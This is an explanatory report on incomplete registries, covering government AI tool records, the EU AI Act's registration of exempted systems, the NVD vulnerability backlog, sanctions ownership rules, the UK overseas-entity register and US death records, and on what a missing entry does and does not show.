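*Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 published records in the spring of 2026. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025, and it did so. This is a real achievement, but the promise excluded any tool that departments found or adopted after March, as well as the public bodies attached to each department, which run many services.

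Nobody knows the total number of tools. When asked how many were in live use across central government, Murray replied that no single mandatory mechanism counts them. Britain therefore can't give even a rough figure, like the Dutch 5%, for the share of tools that the 125 records cover.

Murray also explained that the government enforces the standard through funding requests. A team that asks for money for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds, which gives it a reason to remember the record. The check applies only when a team asks for money, so it would probably miss a free chatbot or an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department has already paid for. A team could also make the commitment and then fail to publish the record.

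### Owners who rate their own systems

Many registries require entries only for systems above a certain level of risk, and the owner usually assesses that risk. Owners can have a reason to rate it low, because the AI Act imposes strict requirements on owners of high-risk systems but adds no duties for minimal-risk ones. In the Dutch survey, public bodies rated their 287 current systems as follows.

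| Rating by the public body | Systems |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 |
| Limited risk | 60 |
| High risk | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The Netherlands Court of Audit says in its English summary that the bodies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The full Dutch report is more cautious and says that the rules "possibly" encourage this. The auditors did not check any of the ratings, so they showed a motive for misrating but not that it happened. The motive should be strongest for systems that a body built itself, because the Act's requirements generally fall on the developer. Yet the bodies rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems (15%) as high-risk, compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%). This is only weak evidence against misrating, since in-house systems may do riskier work.

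The 42 unrated systems may be the more immediate problem. A body that hasn't decided whether a system is high-risk can't know whether it has to register the system, and is unlikely to register it before deciding.

US agencies make a similar decision, but they record it. Under White House rules, agencies presume that certain uses, such as those in law enforcement, are high-impact. Officials may decide that a particular use is not high-impact if its output is not the main basis for any decision with serious effects. FedScoop counted 51 high-impact uses in the DHS inventory of January 2026 and another 46 with the label "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Officials had therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses from the strict requirements for high-impact uses.

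One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only standardised addresses, which are not the principal basis for a decision. Readers may well find this unconvincing, since the tool's full name includes the words "Targeting for Enforcement". But because ELITE has an entry, they can see what DHS decided and dispute it.

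The safeguard is weaker when an agency doesn't give its reasons. In the July 2026 update, Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of an app that travellers use to verify their identity. It gave no justification and erased the risk management information it had previously entered. Bowman told FedScoop that the decision most in need of explanation had received the least. DHS also lowered the rating of a database of visa applicants, but it explained that officers use the tool for searching and not as the main basis for a decision.

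### Null compliance

Outsiders cannot measure compliance with a rule if owners can decide, without telling anyone, that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is the standard example. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose between candidates must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias by race and sex every year, and must publish the results. In 2024, Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

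Eighteen out of 391 is just under 5%, which is close to the Dutch figure and, like it, can't be used as a compliance rate. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. If the students found no audit, the employer might use no such tool, might have judged its tool to be out of scope, might have posted the audit somewhere they didn't find it, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which failing to find an audit shows neither compliance nor a breach.

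The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects candidates from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employers' discretion could also explain these results. An employer that gets a bad result has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, and if it decides the law doesn't, the public never sees the audit.

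When an entry is deleted, the reason can also be unclear. In July 2026, DHS removed its entry for AskTSA, a tool that had helped airport security staff sort travellers' questions since December 2024, and gave no reason. The department may have stopped using the tool, renamed it, merged it into something else or decided that it no longer needed an entry. DHS marked four other tools as "retired", so their status is clear. Only someone who compares the new inventory with an old copy, as FedScoop did, can see that AskTSA was removed.

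### Registering the exempted systems in Europe

An obvious remedy for null compliance is to make owners file an entry when they decide that the main rules don't apply to them. The AI Act requires this, but the European Commission tried to remove the requirement.

The EU AI Act lists sensitive areas, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the developer, conclude that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As originally passed, the Act still required the provider to register the system in the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of a package to simplify the Act. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament both restored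 the requirement.

The argument for dropping the requirement is that it creates work for little benefit. A provider who has correctly concluded that its system is not high-risk has to fill in a form about a product that the Act barely regulates, and regulators receive many entries about harmless software. The argument for keeping it is that nobody else has checked the provider's conclusion. Without the requirement, a regulator who can't find a recruitment tool in the database can't tell whether the provider assessed it and found it not to be high-risk or never assessed it, which is the same problem as in New York. With the requirement, exempted systems have entries, and regulators can pick out the doubtful ones for inspection.

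The compromise kept the entry but shortened the form. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text that Parliament adopted in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, describes the aim as cutting the information that providers must supply, to reduce their costs. The compromise is sensible as long as providers must still give their reasons for a low rating. The American inventories show that outsiders can do little with a low rating that comes without reasons.

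Even then, only providers who accept that their system belongs to one of the sensitive areas will register it. A provider who thinks it belongs to none will not, and others will be unable to see that judgement.

The change became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a customer who doesn't find a system in the EU database can infer almost nothing about whether it is high-risk.

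## Visible and invisible gaps in vulnerability databases

A registry entry won't turn up in a search if the field people search by is blank. The best-documented case is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a registry of software flaws. Its staff fell behind in 2024, and in April 2026 they began to label the records they did not plan to finish, so the NVD is a useful case for judging how much it helps to label gaps.

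### How a scanner finds a flaw

A researcher who discovers a flaw reports it to an organisation that can give it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the numbering programme, lets software companies, open-source projects and national security teams issue numbers within their own areas. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted 506 of these issuers in February 2026. The issuer first reserves a number. Once it publishes a description, the record joins the public CVE List, and the NVD's software copies it within about an hour.

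A computer needs more than the human-readable description, so analysts working for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, "enrich" the record. They add a severity score, a category of weakness, labelled links, and the affected products and versions in a standard format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the product fields take most of the analysts' time, because analysts fill them in by hand and often have to add the product to NIST's dictionary first.

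An organisation with thousands of programs leaves the checking to a scanner. In simplified form, the scanner:

1. lists the installed programs and their versions;
2. converts each name into the standard format;
3. searches the database for records with a matching product and version;
4. reports the matches.

Suppose a hospital runs version 4.1 of a scheduling program, and a record appears for a serious flaw in every version up to 4.2. If an analyst has filled in the product fields, step 3 finds the record and the hospital gets a warning. If the fields are empty, step 3 misses the record, even though its description names the program, and the scanner's report looks the same as if the program had no known flaws. The hospital then reads "no match" as "not affected", making the closed-world assumption without having decided to.

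*VulCPE* (2025) lists incomplete product mappings and inconsistent product names among the reasons existing tools miss flaws. Some scanners take their product data directly from software makers, so they may still detect a flaw when a field in its NVD entry is blank.

### How the backlog grew

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. In February 2024 NIST's contract with the company that supplied them lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required enriching about 6,200 records a month, when NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. For a few months the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also added product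 fields, but it stopped in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, which left the NVD as the only government source of those fields.

Even some urgent records were late. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and federal agencies generally have two weeks to fix each one. The inspectors counted a record as late if NIST had not enriched it within one weekday of CISA listing the flaw, and 34% of the 226 they checked were late. The inspectors chose this strict standard themselves. Still, each day of delay left an agency that relied on the NVD's product fields with one day less to fix the flaw.

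On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, they were still falling behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the three groups that NIST now prioritizes: flaws on CISA's exploited list, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools. NIST labels all other flaws "Not Scheduled", and gave the same label to the backlogged records from before March 2026, none of which were on the exploited list. It acknowledged that the criteria might miss some flaws with a high potential impact, and invited users to request enrichment by email.

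Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted what happened to the records published between 15 April and 15 June.

| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Published, excluding rejected ones | 13,441 |
| Given priority | 8,342 |
| Given priority, with product fields from NIST | 6,755 |
| Given priority, still without them | 1,587 |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 |

About half of the new records (6,686) had no product fields from NIST. Bos's article appeared on a site that advertises a substitute for NIST's enrichment, so Bos had a commercial reason to find a large gap. But the counts come from public status labels, so anyone can repeat them.

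Coverage looks much better across the database as a whole. *VulCPE* found at least one valid product name in 93.55% of NVD entries, but most of those entries date from years when the analysts kept up, so the figure is much too high for this spring's flaws.

The reliability of an empty scan depends on the product. By Bos's count, NIST had filled in the product fields for 81% of the priority records and for none of the others. An empty scan is therefore fairly good evidence that the new records contain nothing about a priority product such as a web browser, but almost no evidence for a niche program outside the priority groups, unless the scanner has another source. The niche program's owner may not know whether it is in a priority group, because NIST has not published an exact list of the products it will enrich.

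### What the label changes

Unfinished records used to be labeled "Awaiting Analysis", which suggested that the details were coming. With the newer label, "Not Scheduled", a person who opens such a record on the NVD's website can see that details are missing and that there is no point in waiting for them. That person can read the description, look for a notice from the software's maker, or email NIST.

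The label does not make the gap visible to the scanner. The scanner searches by product, so it never finds a record that lists no product, and never reads the label on it.

Scanner makers could work round this. A scanner could download every record with blank product fields and search the descriptions for the names of installed programs, though this would produce more false alarms. It could also print the number of recent records it could not check. That would be honest, but a hospital that learned of 5,099 unscheduled records in two months could do little with the information. Programmers adding either feature would also have to look for the label "Deferred", because NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains that downloaded data uses this label where the website shows "Not Scheduled".

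Even careful human readers who know vulnerability databases well can misunderstand a label. On 15 April the NVD's dashboard counted 123,755 records as "Not Scheduled", over a third of all CVE records. By 7 May it counted 46,788. jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) asked where the other 76,967 had gone and compared the dashboard to a street swindle. NIST had probably moved them to another category, "Modified After Enrichment", which the blog had set aside as irrelevant. NIST's April announcement had said it would move the records it deferred in 2025 there, in batches over two weeks. If this is right, the last batch was about a week late, and for three weeks "Not Scheduled" covered both records that had never had product fields and older ones that already had them.

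Declarations also need to be kept accurate. From at least March to July 2025, two of the dashboard's counts were wrong, including the number of records that analysts were working on, so users could not rely on it for the size of the backlog.

Declaring a gap mostly doesn't cure it, but it helps people who see the declaration and have somewhere else to look, as many experts do. When the inspectors surveyed security professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter about the backlog, 75% of those who replied said they now relied less on the NVD. But people who sign a protest letter are unusually well informed, and the NVD had about 300,000 users in the month before the April decision. Declaring a gap also lets outsiders measure it. Bos could count the 5,099 records only because NIST had labelled them.

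### Flaws with no record at all

NIST can label only records that exist. The NVD leaves out flaws whose CVE numbers are still reserved, and many flaws never get a number. Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, notes that many flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, the website software, never get one. A flaw in WordPress itself, "wp2shell", got a number in July 2026, but only after a security company had announced it without one. Before it had a number, a scanner that looked for CVE records could not detect it.

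Flaws also go unrecorded when programmers fix them without announcing the fix. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and the short message that accompanies each change. *Fixseeker* (2025) explains that disclosure guidelines advise programmers not to mention security in that message, because attackers read it too. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) searched the messages of known security fixes for words that would reveal their purpose. It found no such words in 15% of the fixes for Wireshark, a network analysis tool, 37% of those for Linux, and 99% of those for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic.

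A quiet message does little harm if a CVE record follows soon, but often it does not. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) reports that maintainers silently fix more than half of the flaws in open-source software, with no record in the official databases or a severely delayed one. The figure comes from earlier research and combines missing records with late ones, so it does not show how many flaws are never recorded. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who argued that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes got a CVE number at that time. Those that did had been in the main version of the code for an average of 100 days before getting one.

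The practice has a reasonable defence. If the maintainers publicise a flaw on the day they fix it, attackers learn of it before most users have installed the fix. Users who install every update are safe either way. But the practice puts at risk organisations that update a program only when a scanner tells them to, because they have no way of knowing that they should. The defence may also be getting weaker. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes a Google analyst who thinks attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was fixed. If so, leaving the word "security" out of the message hides the flaw from defenders more than from attackers.

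### Exploited flaws missing from the exploited list

Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite estimates that companies fix about 16% of their flaws each month and that attackers have exploited only about 5% of all published flaws. CISA's list is meant to help defenders choose which flaws to fix first. Mell and Spring, who wrote for NIST and CISA, treat a flaw missing from such a list as having "unknown status", which is the open-world assumption. But in practice an unlisted flaw has no deadline, and busy staff are likely to leave it until later.

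Some exploited flaws are missing from the list because of its entry rules. A flaw must have a CVE number, matter to the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a remedy, such as a patch or a workaround. The last condition makes sense for a list of flaws that agencies must fix, since they can't install a patch that doesn't exist. But someone who uses the list to judge which flaws are dangerous could miss one that attackers are exploiting and that has no known remedy yet.

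Other flaws are missing because CISA does not know about the attacks or has not yet listed them. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) points out that the list depends on publicly confirmed exploitation, so it may miss attacks on a few chosen targets. Delays seem to be a smaller problem. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that gathers warnings from social media, picked up eight flaws before CISA listed them, but its lead was less than two days for five of them and at most 13 days for the rest.

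The best recent count is in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. On 3 November 2026 they had evidence from several lists, decoy computers and online posts that 3,758 flaws had been exploited. CISA's list had 1,766 entries, or 47% of that number. The percentage is not CISA's success rate, because many of the other flaws may be outside its scope, and an attempt against a decoy does not show that anyone broke into a real system. The count of 3,758 is not the true total either, because it includes only what somebody had published in machine-readable form.

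Their total was also sensitive to errors in the source data. A first measurement, six days earlier, had given 5,620 flaws. They traced each flaw to its source and found that one data collector had been counting the publication of attack code as an attack. Correcting this cut the total to 3,574, and later data and corrections brought it to 3,758. Against the first total, CISA's share would have been about 31%. Anyone who estimates a registry's coverage by comparing it with a larger collection has to check the larger collection too.

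Mell and Spring tried a different method that needs no rival list. It starts from a public scoring system that estimates, every day, the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. If the scores for successive 30-day periods are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that somebody has exploited the flaw at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

For one flaw in a WordPress plug-in, no single score was above 16%, but the combined chance over 20 periods was 70%. Adding up the combined chances for every flaw within a list's scope gives the minimum number of entries the list should have.

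Several hundred flaws had an almost 100% chance of having been exploited when their scores were combined across periods, and many of them were missing from the exploited lists that Mell and Spring tested. They caution that a flaw may be missing because it is outside a list's scope or because the people who run the list have not heard of the attacks. The original scores also count attempts, so a flaw can score highly because automated tools keep trying it on systems whose owners have already fixed it. Multiplying the scores treats each period as independent, which could turn a small repeated error into near-certainty. Mell and Spring say the margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test the method is not public.

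The method is better at estimating how many entries are missing than at identifying which ones. Because so many flaws have low scores, a good number of them will still be exploited, and even a cut-off as low as 10% included at most 60% of the flaws on CISA's list.

A gap in CISA's list of exploited flaws can also create one in the NVD. Since April 2026, the NVD has given priority for enrichment to every flaw on that list. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a minor program and CISA has not heard about it, the flaw's NVD record probably gets no product fields. Scanners that depend on those fields then miss the flaw, and the program's owners are less likely to discover the attack that would have put it on the list.

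### More than 100,000 records in a year

AI tools have become good at finding flaws, and the number of records has grown much faster than forecasters expected. There were 48,171 CVE records in 2025. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast about 50,000 for the year (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). By mid-year it had raised its forecast to roughly 66,000. The actual number had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

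APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth in CVEs both to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how organisations report flaws. Many of the flaws had existed for years, so the rise does not mean that software became twice as dangerous. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a tracker of CVE records, warns that its dates refer to publication, not discovery. Exploitation has also grown, though apparently more slowly. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

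As researchers report previously unknown flaws, the CVE List covers more of the flaws that exist, but the NVD becomes less complete because its analysts work at about the same pace as before. Bos's count of 6,759 analysed records in two months comes to about 40,000 a year, close to the 2025 figure. The 2025 output was enough to cover 87% of that year's new records, if the analysts had worked on nothing else. The 2026 output would cover 40% at most. An organisation whose scanner depends on NIST's product fields could therefore be missing more known flaws than it did a year ago.

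### Lessons for AI registries

The scanner's mistake can happen in any registry that people search by a particular field. If an AI incident record names the hospital but not the model, a buyer who searches for the model will not find the record. A search by supplier likewise misses the partial entries that the IRS accepted in 2025.

Rules that make one registry depend on another can also create gaps in AI oversight. If an incident database accepted only reports that gave the model's number in an official model registry, its records would be tidy, but it would exclude every incident involving an unregistered model, just as CISA's list excludes flaws without CVE numbers.

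Somebody who finds a flaw in another company's software can usually gain by reporting it, through a cash reward, public credit or a better job, but an AI developer that reports a fault in its own model may face bad publicity, a lawsuit or regulatory scrutiny. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) fell behind because it received more reports than its analysts could handle. An AI registry that relied on developers to report their own faults would be more likely to receive too few reports, and hiring more analysts would not help.

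The closer comparison for an AI developer is the maintainer who quietly fixes a flaw, because both hold information about their own product that would cause trouble if it got out. Outside researchers could still play much the same role with public chatbots as they do in software security, because they can test those chatbots themselves. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or a training run.

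Open-source projects publish every change to their code, so researchers can estimate the number of silent fixes by comparing those changes with the CVE List. But a company that offers its model only over the internet can correct a dangerous fault overnight without publishing anything, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check the registry against.

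## Deliberate omission in sanctions and fraud checks

Many of the gaps described so far come from overwork, late filing or ignorance of the rules, but others exist because somebody gains from them. In selective omission, the missing entries differ systematically from the recorded ones, often because parties with something to hide stay off the list. Banks, tax offices and pension agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI regulators, and auditors have measured some of the results.

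### The decision to report

A company that has to file an entry can compare two costs. Filing costs it an amount C, which includes the paperwork and whatever follows from being listed, such as a tax bill, a lawsuit or lost customers. Not filing costs it a penalty F, but only if somebody finds out, which has a probability q. A company that cares only about money files if

C < qF.

Suppose the penalty is £10 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, so the expected penalty, qF, is £2 million. A company whose only cost of filing is £50,000 of paperwork will file, but one that expects its entry to lead to a £5 million tax bill will not. The companies with the most to hide are therefore the first to stop filing, and the regulator loses the entries it most wants.

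If the registry is the regulator's only source, the chance of detecting an omission, q, is close to zero because the regulator has nothing to compare the registry with. At a q of 0.1%, a £10 million penalty makes filing worthwhile only for companies whose filing costs are below £10,000, and doubling the penalty raises that limit to only £20,000. A second source, such as third-party reports, can have a much larger effect by raising q.

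The formula simplifies real behaviour. Many companies file because the law requires it, and some fail to file because they don't know they have to, like the officials who didn't know that a contractor was using AI. The formula also leaves out the option of filing a false entry. And the subject of an entry isn't always the one who decides. With a sanctions list, the choice may belong to an owner who moves assets into a new company, and with death records, to a relative who doesn't report the death, but they can make much the same comparison.

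### Why average coverage misleads

Suppose that, of 100 fraudulent companies, 80 are careless and 20 are determined to stay off a warning list. The list contains 95% of the careless companies and 10% of the determined ones.

| Companies | Total | Listed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Determined | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 22 |

Coverage is 78%, which sounds respectable, but 18 of the 22 missing companies are determined.

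Now suppose there are also 900 honest companies, none of them listed, and a bank picks one of the 1,000 at random, searches for it and finds nothing. The chance that the company is fraudulent falls from 10% to 2.4%, so the search was worth making. Nearly all the improvement comes from ruling out careless companies, whose share falls from 8% to 0.4%. The chance of dealing with a determined fraudster falls only from 2% to 1.95%.

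If each determined company does ten times as much damage as a careless one, the listed companies account for only 34% of the damage. The people who run the list could add the last four careless companies and report that coverage had risen to 82%, without adding any determined ones. The list also gives a false picture of fraudsters, since only 2 of its 78 entries are determined, compared with one in five of the real total.

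### Companies that no sanctions list names

The American sanctions list does not name every company under sanctions, so it is not safe to rely on alone. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes this list of "blocked" people and companies. Americans must freeze their property and may not do business with them. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company also counts as blocked if blocked parties own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. Alpert and Zhang explain in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* that this holds even if the company itself is not on the list.

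OFAC adds together the stakes of different blocked owners. In an example from Mondaq's *New OFAC Guidance Expands Application of the 50% Rule*, one blocked person owns 25% of a company and another owns 35%, so the company is blocked. An earlier version of the rule would not have blocked it, because a single blocked person had to own half. The rule also applies through chains of companies. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both companies are blocked, even though the person's share of B may be only a quarter.

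A bank that searches the list for company B finds nothing, even though its software has worked properly and OFAC has not forgotten an entry. Testing the software with names known to be on the list would not expose the problem, because the software would find them all. The bank's mistake is to assume that the list names everyone under sanctions. To reach the right answer, it has to find out from another source who owns B, and who owns those owners.

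OFAC could hardly list every company owned by a sanctioned person, because an owner can set up a new one faster than officials can investigate it. A rule based on ownership covers the new company from its first day, but banks then have to identify it instead of the government, and they may know less.

An owner can also evade a fixed threshold by selling or giving away just enough shares to fall below 50%. In March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions, and Alpert and Zhang conclude that the 50 percent rule is now "a floor, not a ceiling" for the checks a company should make. The law firm Davis Polk quotes OFAC as having "encountered numerous instances" of blocked people moving property into trusts, companies and other opaque structures that hid their continuing interest in it. This is good evidence that the evasion happens, because OFAC handles the cases. But it doesn't show how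 often, and OFAC can count only the attempts it discovers.

The Commerce Department has tried a similar rule for exports. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not send certain goods without a licence. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published an "Affiliates Rule" that extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. As under OFAC's rule, the stakes of different listed owners are added together, and indirect ownership counts. The bureau suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Shortly before the year ended, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50%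 Affiliates Rule* (DIGITIMES, 2026) connects the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China.

An exporter who searched the Entity List in October 2025 for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company would have found nothing but still needed a licence. The same search in December 2026 would also find nothing, and the Affiliates Rule would no longer require a licence, though other export controls might. The meaning of a missing name changed while the list stayed the same, so an exporter needs to know the current scope of the restrictions as well as the names.

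Export rules for AI chips now use ownership tests too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These include companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, among other places. A data centre therefore has to trace each customer's parent company, because checking customers' names against a list isn't enough. A customer that wants to hide its parent may make this difficult.

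### Foreign owners of British property

Registers of companies' real owners are supposed to supply information that name lists lack. Britain created one for property in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Foreign companies that own land or buildings there must tell Companies House, the national company registrar, who their "beneficial owners" are, meaning the people who ultimately profit from or control them. Companies that already owned property had until 31 January 2023 to do so.

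In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) checked this ownership register against HM Land Registry's published list of foreign companies that hold legal title to property in England and Wales. They could not find 5,500 of the listed companies in the register as it stood on 1 August 2023.

Some of the 5,500 companies had not broken the law. Companies that bought their property before 1999 are exempt. Others had sold their property, but the Land Registry's list might not show it yet. The two lists also had no identification numbers in common, so the computer had to match companies by name, and a typing error could make it miss a match. To see how often this happened, the researchers searched by hand for 100 randomly chosen unmatched companies and found 13. They then made low and high estimates of how many companies had failed to register.

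| Foreign companies owning property | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not found in the ownership register | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Exempt because they bought before 1999 | −300 | −300 |
| Had already sold their property | −800 | 0 |
| Registered, but missed by the computer | −1,100 | −300 |
| Failed to register | 3,400 | 4,900 |

(The first column is out by 100 because the published figures are rounded.) The result is between 12% and 17% of all the foreign companies that owned property in England and Wales. The method works because the Land Registry keeps its list for another purpose, and a company that wants to own a house has to appear on it even if it wants to stay out of the ownership register. Anyone with both lists can identify likely offenders, so q need not be near zero if somebody at Companies House compares them.

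The public could not see essential information about the beneficial owners of 71% of the 152,000 properties held by foreign companies. Failure to register was the smaller part of this problem. At least 27% of the registered companies were part of a trust, an arrangement in which one party holds property for the benefit of another. Companies House collected details of many trusts but did not publish them. For about 17,000 properties, the company was itself a trustee, and no part of government received the details.

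Another 10% of companies named no beneficial owner. Some may have been breaking the rules, but naming no one can be legal, because companies generally had to list only shareholders with stakes above 25%. Advani and colleagues imagine five sanctioned oligarchs who each own a fifth of a company that owns expensive houses in London. None would have to appear in the register. If all five were on OFAC's list, the company would be blocked under the 50 percent rule, since together they own all of it. But a bank relying on the British register could not discover this, because the register would not contain the stakes the bank has to add up.

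Poux said in LSE's announcement of the study that most of the register's problems were self-inflicted and came from flawed legislation. The government disputed the study's standard, arguing that the register was meant to identify the owners of the foreign companies, who are not always the people who benefit from the property, and that only public authorities needed to see the information on trusts. The register did better on that narrower test, but essential information was still missing for about 38% of the companies.

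It is harder to say whether the missing owners are the ones with most to hide. Advani and colleagues write that people who keep their names out of public view are "not randomly selected", and that the corrupt are certain to have exploited any gap. This is probably right, because people with more to hide have more reason not to report. But the study measures only the size of the gaps, and nobody can compare hidden owners with visible ones without first identifying the hidden ones.

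The register contained 19,790 companies the day after the deadline and 28,897 six months later. Some of the newcomers may have registered because they were about to buy a property, but many had probably just missed the deadline. Counting every company missing in February as an evader would therefore have greatly overstated evasion.

### Deaths missing from the American file

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and other benefits to about 70 million people, and has to stop when they die. It keeps a file called the Numident, with a record for everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. When the SSA learns of a death from a state, a relative or a funeral director, it adds the date to that person's record. It also compiles the recorded deaths into a "Death Master File" for other agencies. The Death Master File is a warning list, and if a death is missing from it,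 the payments continue.

The SSA's inspector general (SSA OIG) has tested the file against state death records. For its *Match of California Death Information Against Social Security Administration Records* (2021), auditors obtained the details of 16.1 million people who had died in California since 1905 and looked for them in the Numident and among people receiving benefits. SSA OIG's *Match of Colorado Death Information Against Social Security Administration Records* (2021) used the same method on 2.2 million deaths.

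| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Missing deaths of people not receiving benefits | 438,860 | 8,773 |
| Share who died before the state's electronic reporting | 98.9% | 81% |
| People apparently paid after death | 245 | 194 |
| Share who died once electronic reporting had begun | 80% | 93% |
| Amount paid after death | $21.3 million | $8.6 million |

The harmless gaps and the ones that cost money are almost entirely different groups. In California, nearly all of the harmless gaps were old deaths from the days of paper records. Most of the dead people still being paid had died after 2005, when the state was already reporting deaths to the SSA electronically. Adding all 438,860 missing deaths would have made the file much more complete but would not have stopped any of the SSA's own payments, though other agencies might have stopped some of theirs.

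This resembles the example of the careless and determined companies, but the auditors did not establish why the deaths were missing, and deliberate concealment is only one possibility. The SSA rejects electronic reports that fail its format and identity checks, so clerical errors may explain some of the missing deaths. One pensioner's daughter reported the death to the state of California in 2006, but the SSA kept paying until July 2020, about $300,000 in all.

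Fraud can also concentrate around a gap that arose innocently. At least eight of the California cases appeared to involve identity theft. In one, somebody used the details of a child who had died in the 1950s to claim benefits in 2008, eventually receiving about $100,000. The child's death was missing from the file, but it had not been left out to enable fraud. A thief who uses the identity of someone whose death is on file is much more likely to fail, so successful frauds will tend to involve missing records even if the records went missing at random.

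The method also flags living people as dead. The auditors first identified 386 people in California who were receiving benefits and seemed to be dead, but 89 of them were alive. If the SSA had stopped paying everyone who matched a death record, it would have cut off nearly one living person for every three who were dead.

The size of such a gap is easy to misread. SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose records had no date of death. The Census Bureau put the number of Americans aged 100 or over at about 86,000, so almost all of the 18.9 million were dead. About 13.3 million would have been older than the oldest known person in the world. But only about 44,000 were receiving payments. That is fewer than the number of living centenarians, so most of the recipients may well have been entitled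 to the money.

The SSA declined to fill in the missing dates. It had estimated that this would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million and thought the benefit to itself would be small. It also feared that it might record living people as dead and release their personal details. This position is reasonable for the SSA's own payments, but the inspector general replied that other organisations use the same file. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or more, and one of those numbers appeared on 405 wage reports. A bank or an employer that checks such a number against the death file may find nothing wrong.

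Better coverage would not have prevented every payment to the dead. SSA OIG's *Numident Death Alerts* (2022) found that the SSA had kept paying 1,300 people for months or years after recording their deaths, at a cost of about $14 million. In most of these cases, the SSA's computers had produced an alert that staff had not dealt with.

### What a leaky list is worth

People who run incomplete registries often reply that the lists still make evasion harder. *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (Companies House, 2026) makes this case for the British register. Foreign companies have to register before they can buy, sell or transfer property, so an owner who doesn't register may be unable to sell. Companies House adds that its analysts pass suspicious patterns to other agencies, and that the tax authority has reported more opportunities to find unpaid tax.

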